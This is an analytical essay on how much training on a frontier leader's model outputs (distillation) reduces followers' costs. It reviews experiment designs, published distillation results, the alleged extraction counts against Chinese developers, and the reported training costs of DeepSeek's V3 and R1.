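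The experiment doesn't measure leakage directly, because the new recipe may contain ideas that came from the leader. Researchers could partly fix this with a third recipe that uses only methods they can trace to someone other than the leader. Tracing the methods would take some investigation, and would be nearly impossible for those that several companies developed at about the same time.

They would also need working software for both generations of chips and enough money for large runs. Results from small models could mislead, since the most important improvements seem to help large runs more. They would also have to tune the old recipe as carefully as the new one. If engineers spend a month tuning the new recipe but run the old one with its original settings, they will exaggerate the progress between the two.

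Researchers have carried out parts of this design at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* removed modern improvements one at a time. The speed competition for training small GPT-2-like models kept the chips fixed while the recipes changed. Nobody seems to have published results for all four combinations for a model near the frontier.

### Comparing developers with and without access

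Neither of those designs uses a change in a follower's access to the leader. We could measure the effect of access more directly by comparing developers that gain access with developers that don't, before and after the change. Economists call this difference-in-differences.

Suppose a leader starts selling access to its models in some countries but not others. Before the change, developers in the countries that will get access (the exposed group) pay $80 million on average to reach a certain capability, and developers elsewhere (the unexposed group) pay $120 million. Two years later, the exposed group pays $8 million and the unexposed group pays $30 million.

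The exposed developers' costs fell by a factor of 10, while the others' fell by a factor of 4. If both groups' costs would have fallen by the same factor without access, leakage reduced the exposed developers' costs by a factor of 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. Comparing only the later costs would give a factor of 3.75, because the exposed developers' costs were already lower by a factor of 1.5 before they had access.

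The unexposed group serves as the isolated entrant here, so the estimate depends on whether its developers are really isolated. If the exposed developers release their models' weights, the unexposed ones can download them and learn from the leader indirectly. Throughout the table, the common trend cuts costs by a factor of 4, and leakage cuts the exposed developers' costs by a further factor of 2.5. Only the share of the leakage benefit that reaches the unexposed group, measured in logarithms, varies.

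| Share of the benefit reaching unexposed developers | Fall in their costs | Estimated leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0× | 2.5 |
| A quarter | 5.0× | 2.0 |
| Half | 6.3× | 1.6 |
| Three quarters | 8.0× | 1.3 |
| All | 10× | 1.0 |

If all of the leakage also reaches the comparison group, the estimate shows none, even though every developer has benefited. If costs fall by a factor of 10 in the exposed group and 4 in the comparison group, an analyst can't tell from these two numbers how much leakage passed on. If none did, leakage cut costs by a factor of 2.5. If half did, leakage cut them by a factor of 6.25, and the common decline was only a factor of 1.6. Open models make this problem severe, because a developer anywhere can use them on the day of release.

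Other changes at the same time could bias the result in either direction. If a government also restricts chip exports to the countries that lose access to the leader's models, the harm from worse chips will look like an effect of losing access. Developers may also collect outputs before they lose access or use an intermediary afterward, which would make the effect look smaller than it is.

Closing access also measures something different from opening it, because a developer that loses access keeps what it has already learned. A cut-off therefore shows the value of further leakage, not of all the leakage so far.

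Another problem is that very few developers work near the frontier. If models vary in efficiency as much as Mertens and colleagues found, each group would need about 40 models before the change and 40 after it for an estimate of 2.5 to be just twice its standard error. Even then, the 95% range would run from about 1 to 6. A convincing study would therefore probably have to look at smaller models, or find a group of developers that are unusually similar to each other.

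Leaders have changed who can use their models, so there are changes in access that researchers could study. But no published study seems to have compared training costs in this way, and most of the developers concerned don't disclose their costs.

### Matching leaks to later gains

A study modelled on Glitz and Meyersson's would replace industrial sectors with skills such as coding, mathematics and biology. It would test whether a follower that collected many of the leader's coding outputs then improved more in coding than in other skills, and more than developers that had collected none. General progress in coding would affect all developers, and a follower's general competence would affect all its skills, so neither could easily explain this pattern.

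A design that can tell leakage from a common trend would need a dated record of what leaked, to whom and on what subject, along with regular tests of each follower's models on questions they hadn't seen. It would also need data on each follower's costs or training compute, because otherwise a follower that simply spent more on coding would look as if it had learned from the leak.

A leader has some of this information in its customer logs, and Anthropic's count of MiniMax's exchanges with Claude must come from such records. But a leader sees only the extraction it detects and doesn't know which outputs the follower used, whereas Glitz and Meyersson had the thief's own archive. The leader also has a commercial reason to overstate the damage.

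The number of leaks is a poor measure of their value. Most of what the Stasi collected was apparently of little use, and millions of routine answers might likewise matter less than one engineer's account of a failed experiment. A follower also chooses its targets, as the Stasi did. A company about to spend heavily on coding will probably collect coding outputs first, so its later improvement may come from the spending rather than from those outputs.

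To get around this, researchers could look for interruptions that the follower didn't plan, the equivalent of an informant retiring. For example, a leader might close a batch of accounts because of a payment problem. If the follower's progress slowed soon afterwards in only the skills it had used those accounts for, that would be fairly strong evidence of leakage. Nobody appears to have published such a study for AI. It would require the leader to share its logs and the followers to disclose their costs.

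### Training the same model with and without a teacher

The simplest way to remove the trend is to run an experiment that varies only the training data. Researchers train one copy of a student model on a stronger model's outputs and another copy on different data. Both runs use the same chips and methods at the same date, so any difference in the cost of reaching a given capability comes from the data.

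This experiment needs less cooperation than the other designs, because anyone with some computing power and permission to use a teacher's outputs can run it. The hard part is deciding what to give the second student in place of those outputs. If it gets no extra data, the experiment measures the value of having more data from any source. A real follower cut off from the leader would pay people to write examples, generate its own or use an open model. The fairest comparison therefore gives both students the same total budget and lets the second spend it on the best available alternative.

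Even then, the second student may not be isolated. Text written by AI models is now all over the internet, so a student trained on recent web pages has already learned a bit from the leader. This makes the teacher look less valuable than it is. Training only on older text would avoid the problem, but the student would then be worse at some tasks because it would know less about recent events and software.

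This is the only one of the five designs that researchers have carried out often, mostly with fairly small models, and the only one in which the experimenter decides who gets the leader's help. But it tests only the help that comes from model outputs. Both students benefit equally from published papers, former staff and knowing that the capability is possible, so comparing them can't show how much any of these saved the follower.

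## How much does training on a leader's outputs save?

The most direct way to measure this saving is to train the same student model with and without a teacher. The measured saving depends on what the student receives, and in many laboratory studies the student gets far more from its teacher than a follower can get from a leader.

### What a follower can learn from text

Distillation in its original sense, which dates from 2015, trains the student to match the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. If the teacher's probability for token *v* is *p(v)* and the student's is *q(v)*, training reduces the sum, over all tokens, of

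*p(v)* × ln(*p(v)* ÷ *q(v)*)

This sum reaches zero only when the two models agree about every token.

A follower normally can't train a student to match the teacher's full set of probabilities, because companies that sell access to their models return text without them. *SODA* (2026) describes the usual method in this "black-box" setting. The follower sends the teacher many prompts, saves the responses, and trains the student to predict them, reducing −ln *q(y)* for each token *y* that the teacher wrote. Over enough text, this pushes the student in the same direction as matching the probabilities would, because the teacher writes each token about as often as its probability implies. But each response shows only one of the tokens the teacher could have written at each step, so the student learns less from it than it would from the full probabilities.

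Some methods can make up for this. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested one that uses the teacher's answers to write a marking scheme, then grades the student's own attempts against it. With the same teacher and student, this text-only method equalled the best contest-mathematics score of a probability-matching method, using 1,600 samples instead of 15,400. The model calls would have cost about $1,500.

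A follower can also use a leader's model without copying its answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on the open model Olmo 3, describes most distillation as fairly mundane data processing in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A model turns a lot of existing text into a smaller amount of better text. Several models can do this, so a follower that lost access to one leader could often switch to another model.

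### What the follower still has to do itself

In reinforcement learning, the attempts that training rewards or penalises have to come from the model being trained, so the follower can't get them from the leader. As Lambert points out, generating these attempts takes most of the compute.

Distilled data therefore seems to be mainly a starting point. Reinforcement learning works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally, and a few worked examples from a stronger model can quickly get it to that stage. After that, most of the improvement comes from the model's own trial and error. A follower can also get started without a stronger model's outputs. DeepSeek trained one version of its R1 reasoning model from a pre-trained base with reinforcement learning alone, although this was less efficient and the results were a bit untidy. Another option is to have the model generate many attempts,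 train it on the correct ones, and repeat.

On this view, the real bottlenecks are finding varied tasks that the model can't cheat on and grading its attempts reliably. But even if copied answers are only a starting point, a leader's model may save the follower some of this later work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek used Claude to grade answers for reinforcement learning, and lists generating tens of thousands of tasks among the purposes of distillation campaigns.

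The saving has probably shrunk over time. In a later post, *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation mattered more before developers scaled up reinforcement learning, because fine-tuning on examples used to account for a much larger share of a model's improvement over its base model.

### What R1 taught the Qwen models

The best-known example of a large gain comes from DeepSeek, which fine-tuned several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's answers. Epoch AI compares their scores on contest mathematics (AIME), a broader set of competition problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond):

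| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Compared with R1, the 32B student is much smaller than it appears in the table, because R1 has 671 billion weights in total and uses only some of them for each token.

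Epoch AI estimates that distillation let the students reach their GPQA scores with several times less pre-training compute than usual, and their MATH scores with orders of magnitude less. It is rightly suspicious of this difference. The students' MATH scores depend little on model size, since the 32B model is 21 times as large as the 1.5B model but scores only 10 points higher. When extra compute raises a score only slowly, even a small gain from better data looks equivalent to an enormous amount of compute. GPQA scores are harder to raise with better data, but they need adjusting for guessing. Each question has four options, so guessing earns 25%, and the smallest student scores only 9 points above that.

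These estimates also compare R1's answers with no extra data at all, and not with equally good data from somewhere else.

For a broader set of abilities, Epoch AI relies on two rough comparisons. In one, Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks while training on one-sixth as many tokens, which for models of equal size means roughly one-sixth the compute. Distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training process, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. That estimate also excludes the resources used to make the data. According to Lambert, the Olmo team used millions of GPU-hours on a supercomputer, plus cloud credits, to generate synthetic data.

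The other comparison is with OpenAI's mini models, which may be several times smaller than the models they came from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. A smaller model is cheaper to run, but it isn't clear how much less it cost to develop, since OpenAI had to build the large one first.

Based on this evidence, Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation could narrow a tenfold compute gap severalfold but wouldn't close it. For example, a fourfold gain would leave an effective gap of 2.5-fold. The savings could be much larger for a developer that wants only one narrow skill, but they disappear as the student model gets smaller. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad abilities.

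### Controlled experiments

Some papers report far larger savings than Epoch AI's estimate. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) compares about 1.2 million GPU-hours for training an 8-billion-weight model from scratch with about 622 for its distilled counterpart, a ratio of almost 2,000. But the 622 GPU-hours can't plausibly include the student's pre-training. Even at an H100 chip's full rated speed, they would cover fewer than 50 billion tokens for a model of that size, while developers usually pre-train such models on trillions. The paper seems to compare all of one model's training with only the last step of the other's.

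*The Distillation Game* (2026) used a better control. It fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, on reasoning written by three commercial models. The control was the same model fine-tuned on only the questions and final answers.

| Training data | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Competition mathematics (MATH) |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
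| Reasoning from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Reasoning from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The teachers' reasoning raised the score by about 50 points on school mathematics. On competition mathematics, it added only 1 to 5 points to what the student gained from questions and answers, and most of the improvement over the untrained model came without a teacher. The starting scores are also oddly low. A model that scores under 1% on school mathematics may be failing to format its answers as the test requires, so some of the gain on that test may come from better formatting.

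Neither comparison holds compute constant. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* by counting the operations used in reinforcement learning and in on-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation, the student model generates its own answers and is trained to improve each token using a teacher model's probabilities. In theory, this should save a lot of compute, because the student gets feedback on every token, while reinforcement learning only provides feedback on whether the whole answer was right.

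However, running the teacher takes additional compute. Reinforcement learning took 10 operations per student weight for each token, and checking that token with the teacher added 2 per teacher weight. For a 4-billion-weight student, a 32-billion-weight teacher raises the compute per token from 40 billion to 104 billion operations. The students also began to write longer and longer answers, which increased the compute further.

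When other settings were equal, distillation from an outside teacher generally did worse than reinforcement learning. In one coding test, reinforcement learning brought the student to 46.4%, while distillation from an 8-billion-weight teacher peaked at 36.7% after using about 76 times as much compute. Distillation from the larger teacher peaked at 28.7%. Liu and colleagues also selected mathematics problems that the student had failed in all 32 tries and the teacher usually solved. A teacher should help most on such problems, but reinforcement learning still did better.

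The one exception was that an outside teacher saved compute in mathematics when the student made a single attempt at each problem instead of eight. This advantage disappeared in coding and when training covered several subjects.

The saving was much larger when the teacher was a copy of the student that had already been through reinforcement learning. Distillation then matched the teacher in mathematics with one-fiftieth of the compute that the original reinforcement learning had taken. This doesn't help a follower much, because the follower has to train the teacher first. The method is more useful for combining several specialist models into one. For mathematics and coding, training two specialists and combining them took 42% less compute in total than training one model on both.

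Developers including DeepSeek and Moonshot now use distillation to merge their own specialist models. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) reports that most frontier developers adopted the technique this year. Frequent mentions of distillation in a follower's technical report therefore don't imply that the follower trained on a leader's outputs.

Other results favour distillation. Alibaba reported that on-policy distillation brought a small Qwen3 model to 74.4% on a mathematics contest with about a tenth of the compute used by reinforcement learning. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) states that for models of up to 14 billion weights, reinforcement learning usually does worse than distillation and takes much more compute. Part of the disagreement may come from the experimental settings. Liu and colleagues point out that many published comparisons give the two methods different numbers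 of attempts per problem, or don't report the number. The starting model and the choice of teacher also matter.

The strongest teacher may not be the best one. *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation* (2026) reproduced an earlier finding that when a student learns from a teacher during pre-training, the benefit eventually shrinks as the teacher gets stronger. With the largest teacher, an ordinary student's prediction error fell by only 2.57%. If this also holds for large models that learn from text, a follower might do nearly as well with a weaker open model as with the leader's best one.

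None of these experiments matches the situation of a follower near the frontier. The students are small, and Liu and colleagues' method requires the teacher's probabilities, which a follower can't get from a closed model. Their negative result therefore doesn't rule out a saving from training on the teacher's text. Still, the experiments make it hard to defend any general claim that a teacher cuts training compute by a factor of 10 or more.

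### The saving is a difference in cost

Even very valuable outputs may save a follower little, because the follower could replace them with data from its own model, an open model or people. American developers already spend heavily on worked solutions written by experts, which they buy from companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor.

Suppose a follower needs 500,000 worked solutions to programming problems, each 10,000 tokens long. The prices here are invented. The leader charges $20 per million tokens for its model, which solves every problem at the first attempt, so the solutions cost $100,000. The rest of the follower's budget is $9.9 million, for a total of $10 million.

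Without the leader's outputs, the follower could generate solutions with its own model at $4 per million tokens. Ten attempts at each problem would cost $200,000, and the follower would keep one correct solution for each problem the model solved. The model would fail on the hardest tenth, so the follower would pay people $100 for each of those 50,000 solutions, or $5 million in total. An open model from another developer might need only two attempts per problem and fail on only the hardest 2%.

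| Source of the solutions | Cost of the data | Total cost | Imitation advantage from the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's model | $0.1m | $10.0m | – |
| An open model, and people for the hardest 2% | $1.04m | $10.9m | 1.1 |
| The follower's own model, and people for the hardest 10% | $5.2m | $15.1m | 1.5 |
| People for everything | $50m | $59.9m | 6.0 |

Training on the leader's outputs cuts the follower's costs here by a factor of 1.1 or 1.5, depending on whether a suitable open model exists. Valuing the outputs at what people would charge to write them all would give a factor of 6, but the follower would never pay that much while it had cheaper alternatives.

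Most of the cost in the third row comes from problems the follower's model can't solve, so the saving depends on how far behind the follower is. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) keeps an outside frontier model as the teacher because a model can learn from its own successes only where it already has some competence, which a 4-billion-weight student typically lacks on realistic web tasks. A follower with a strong model can learn much more from its own successes than a beginner can, so it saves less by training on a leader's outputs.

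Reusing the data reduces the saving further. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) measures the energy that distillation takes and gives a formula for the number of students that have to share one set of teacher outputs before the whole process uses less energy than ordinary fine-tuning:

*N* = teacher's one-time energy ÷ (energy per ordinary student − energy per distilled student)

Training *N* models on the same data divides the one-time cost per model by *N*, which also applies to data bought from people. If the follower in the example uses its solutions to train five similar models, the alternative data costs $1.04 million per model instead of $5.2 million, and the advantage falls from 1.5 to 1.1.

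The calculation may understate the benefit for followers that have money but can't buy enough chips, such as the Chinese developers described earlier. Generating data takes computing power, and Lambert describes access to an API (a paid connection to another company's model) as one of the few ways such developers can get more of it. Generating the data on their own chips could delay their other work by months, and a price comparison doesn't include that delay.

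### How much the leaders say was taken

All the available counts of what followers collected come from their accusers. Anthropic published the largest set, first in February 2026 and then in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026).

| Developer | Exchanges with Claude, February report | Exchanges with Claude, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
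| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |

Between these two reports, Anthropic sent US senators a letter dated 10 June. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that the letter attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba. This period overlaps with the September report's, so we can't add the two numbers. On 30 September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI had also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

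From the February figures, Lambert estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 per exchange. By comparison, Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks ten times as much would be reasonable. Epoch AI puts MiniMax's share at perhaps 100 billion tokens and notes that about 4 billion were enough to distil R1. Lambert expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4. The 12.1 million exchanges from July can't have contributed to the version of V4 that CAISI tested in April.

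These volumes would have been cheap to buy. At the hypothetical price of $20 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges of the length Lambert assumes would cost $2.6 million to $6.5 million, or 2–5% of MiniMax's $141 million compute budget. The imitation advantage depends on how much more MiniMax would have spent on a substitute, which nobody outside the company knows.

The same conversion would give Alibaba between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. That is hard to reconcile with a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies, which the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued in September. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that the advisory accuses six companies of extracting "billions of tokens" since 2024. Perhaps the agencies used "billions" loosely, or Alibaba's exchanges were much shorter than Lambert assumed.

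Not every exchange is a training example. Anthropic reports that Z.ai used most of its exchanges over one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Moonshot allegedly used some of its exchanges to answer its own customers' questions.

### Does this explain the catch-up?

The US agencies make the strongest claim. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes their advisory, which calls distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models. Anthropic wrote in February that its rivals' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a weaker claim, quoted by Just Security, that distillation is part of the reason for China's rapid progress.

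The Chinese government rejects these accusations too. Its commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026). In July, Beijing had made the reverse accusation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The companies have said less. TechInformed reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February allegations, and Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about the June letter.

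Some people with no stake in the companies also doubt that distillation explains so much. In written testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan called the campaigns serious but argued that they don't fully explain Chinese developers' progress, because distillation can improve a model only so much and these developers publish real innovations of their own. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence after US officials accused Moonshot over Kimi K3. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns in an April memo, but acknowledged in the same memo that the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

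Lambert thinks Anthropic is right to be concerned, and that a developer without a full training process for some skill can gain a lot by distilling it from the best model. But Lambert doesn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese developers' post-training, and thinks its effect on the lag would be hard to measure. Outsiders can't see how much other use the developers made of American models. Adding a teacher's outputs to a training process is also a research problem, and sometimes makes the student worse.

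Lambert's view seems closest to the experimental evidence, although the agencies could be right about the companies' strategy and wrong about the saving. A developer may build its whole process around a leader's outputs because they're the cheapest option, and still be able to replace them for a moderate sum. The size of the saving can't be determined from the exchange counts, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures quantifies how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI. Anthropic says its own research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it hasn't published the size of the gains or what the same student models would have learned from other data.

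## Was DeepSeek's low cost due to leakage or to the trend?

DeepSeek has published unusually detailed training costs for two of its models, V3 and R1, so we can apply the arithmetic to a real case. The costs looked so low that Nvidia's shares fell by 17% between 24 and 27 January 2025. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) links much of the fall to fear that AI would need far fewer chips than investors had assumed.

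### What DeepSeek says it spent

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion of them for each token, a design called mixture of experts. DeepSeek then built R1, its reasoning model, on V3's pre-trained base and released it on 20 January 2025. The figures for V3 come from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and those for R1 from the updated version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

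| Stage | H800 chip hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328m |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238m |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $0.010m |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576m** |
| R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $0.202m |
| Creating training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $0.010m |
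| R1 itself | 41,000 | $0.082m |
| **R1's added training** | **147,000** | **$0.294m** |

The dollar figures are estimates rather than actual spending, and they depend on the price assumed for a chip hour. DeepSeek multiplied its chip hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. For Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, Taboga quotes a Stanford AI Index estimate of $170 million. That is about $5.50 an hour, and at that price V3 would have cost $15 million. Llama's published cost is 30 times V3's, but Llama took only 11 times as many chip hours.

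V3's total also excludes the earlier research and the experiments on designs, methods and data. Its post-training cost only $10,000 partly because V3 learned to reason from one of DeepSeek's own early R1 models, and that figure doesn't include training the R1 model. R1's figure excludes trial runs on a smaller model.

These omissions could be very large. Amodei's January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* cites an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. That many chips would supply 438 million chip-hours in a year, and V3's training took 0.6% of that. People who said that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions were comparing the cost of a final training run with whole company budgets.

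The reported chip-hours are plausible. Multiplying 6 by 37 billion weights and 14.8 trillion tokens gives 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so over those hours each chip would have run at about a third of its rated speed for 16-bit numbers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied standard formulas to V3 and predicted 2.5 million hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But both checks rely on DeepSeek's reported number of training tokens. As Amodei points out, outsiders can verify the size of the model but not how much text DeepSeek trained it on.

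### Amodei's case that V3 was on trend

Amodei argues that V3's cost was roughly what we should have expected. The essay compares V3 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the argument has three steps:

1. The cost of a given capability falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so by January 2025 a model as good as these two should have cost 3 to 4 times less than they did.
2. V3 was weaker than they were by a factor of about 2 in compute, which Amodei considers generous to DeepSeek.
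3. Together, these mean it would be "totally normal" for V3 to cost about 8 times less.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, so Amodei concludes that V3's $5.6 million was "on-trend at best". As another example of the trend, he notes that Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after GPT-4 and beat it on almost all benchmarks at about a tenth of the price to users.

The factor of 8 is based on a full year of progress, but the same essay puts V3 only 7 to 10 months behind the American models. If costs fall fourfold per year, the common cost decline over that lag is a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. A model half as good in compute terms should then cost 4.5 to 6.3 times less, rather than 8 times less. The table gives the imitation advantage for these lags and three readings of "a few" tens of millions.

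| Assumed cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | If V3 was weaker by a factor of 2 | If V3 was equally good |
|---|---|---|
| $20m | 0.6 to 0.8 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| $30m | 0.8 to 1.2 | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| $50m | 1.4 to 2.0 | 2.8 to 4.0 |

Amodei's conclusion therefore holds if Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost up to about $30 million and V3 was that much weaker. If Sonnet cost $50 million and the two models were equally good, V3 was up to four times cheaper than the trend predicts.

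It's hard to say how much weaker V3 was. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 did worse than an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions (59% against 65%) and on fixing software bugs (42% against 51%). It did far better in contest mathematics (39% against 16%). Amodei concedes that a single factor is a crude average of such differences. He also relies partly on Anthropic's internal tests, which outsiders can't check.

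Amodei also has an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the essay's purpose is to defend export controls on chips. A cheap Chinese model weakens the case for those controls less if its cost was predictable. But the head of a leading company also has a motive to blame leakage, and Amodei declined to take a position on whether DeepSeek had distilled Western models.

Even an imitation advantage of exactly 1 wouldn't prove that nothing leaked. The measured trend already includes some leakage, and DeepSeek's weaker chips may have cancelled part of any gain from leakage.

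### What OpenAI alleges and DeepSeek denies

In OpenAI's first public statement, nine days after R1's release, a spokesperson said DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its work on the outputs of OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model* (2025) adds that OpenAI told the Financial Times it had seen evidence of distillation, which its terms of service forbid. In a February 2026 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers and of using new methods to get around OpenAI's defences (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI doesn't appear to have published an estimate of how much any of this saved DeepSeek.

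Others have treated the allegation as settled. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood stated that DeepSeek created R1 through a "distillation attack", and cited a DeepSeek paper that describes the use of external data. But *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used R1-Zero to generate the worked examples that prepared R1 for reinforcement learning, then had V3 and human annotators tidy them up.

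DeepSeek denies only part of the allegation. It told the referees of its Nature paper that R1 hadn't learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The company says it pre-trained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books and didn't deliberately add synthetic data. But it also says some of those pages contained a significant number of answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek hasn't published the training data, so nobody outside the company can check these claims.

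There are fairly good reasons to believe DeepSeek's denial that it used OpenAI's reasoning examples. OpenAI's o1 showed users only its final answers, so a follower couldn't simply copy its reasoning. R1-Zero also learned to reason without such examples. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct, properly formatted answers raised its score in contest mathematics from 15.6% to 77.9%, close to the finished R1's 79.8%. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek hadn't used OpenAI's examples, but thought other groups' replications showed that the method probably works well enough without them.

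V3's base could still have picked up some reasoning from AI-written text on the web. To test this, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before OpenAI announced o1. The resulting model scored 22.3% on the same contest, against 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. It can't have learned this from o1, though it may have learned something from older models. The result may also depend on the starting model, because two other small models in the same paper improved little on this contest.

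Epoch AI also mentions evidence from words and phrases that particular models use unusually often. It says these patterns could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on text from OpenAI's models to training on text from Google's Gemini, but it doesn't know how much weight to give them.

OpenAI and DeepSeek could both be telling the truth if DeepSeek used OpenAI's outputs for something other than reasoning, such as ordinary conversation. Some leakage through the web is close to certain, since DeepSeek acknowledges that its web data contained OpenAI's outputs. Deliberate distillation for V3 or R1 is possible but unproven, and either way the allegations provide no number for the equation.

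### A harder pair: o1 and R1

Amodei describes R1 as essentially a replication of o1, and this pair is harder to reconcile with the trend. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train and speculatively puts o1 at 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>. On these figures, the raw reduction is a factor of 10. Cheaper chips don't affect a count of operations, so the common decline here comes only from better methods and data.

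OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, about four months before DeepSeek released R1. But OpenAI had probably finished developing o1 some time earlier, so the real lag could be more like eight months. The table shows what remains of the tenfold saving after we divide it by the trend in falling costs.

| Gain from methods per year | Trend over 4 months | Residual | Trend over 8 months | Residual |
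|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.4 | 6.9 | 2.1 | 4.8 |
| 6× | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| 10× | 2.2 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 |

At 3× a year, the trend leaves a residual of about 7 or 5. Hardly any of it can be an imitation advantage from distilling o1, because of where the operations were used.

In its figure for o1, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and that post-training added relatively little. R1's added training also took only about 5% of the finished model's chip hours. Nearly all of the tenfold gap is therefore between the two base models, GPT-4o and V3. DeepSeek says V3's knowledge cutoff is July 2024, two months before anyone outside OpenAI could use o1, so o1's outputs can't have been in V3's pre-training data.

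Suppose that copying o1 saved DeepSeek nine-tenths of the compute for R1's added training. Without the copying, that stage would have taken 1.47 million hours instead of 147,000. The total would have risen from about 2.9 million hours to 4.3 million, a factor of only 1.5. For leakage to explain a residual of 5, it would also need to have greatly reduced the compute for pre-training, through methods that OpenAI hadn't published or through text from its older models.

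Comparing the base models also suggests using a lag of seven months, since OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and DeepSeek released V3 that December. The residual of about 5 is therefore more appropriate than 7.

### What else could fill the gap

DeepSeek's own engineering probably accounts for some of the residual. Llama 3.1-405B uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, 10.9 times as many as V3 uses. Training it took 11.1 times as many chip hours, yet *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) judges its performance comparable to V3's or worse. V3 therefore seems to have needed fewer chip hours mostly because it uses fewer weights per token.

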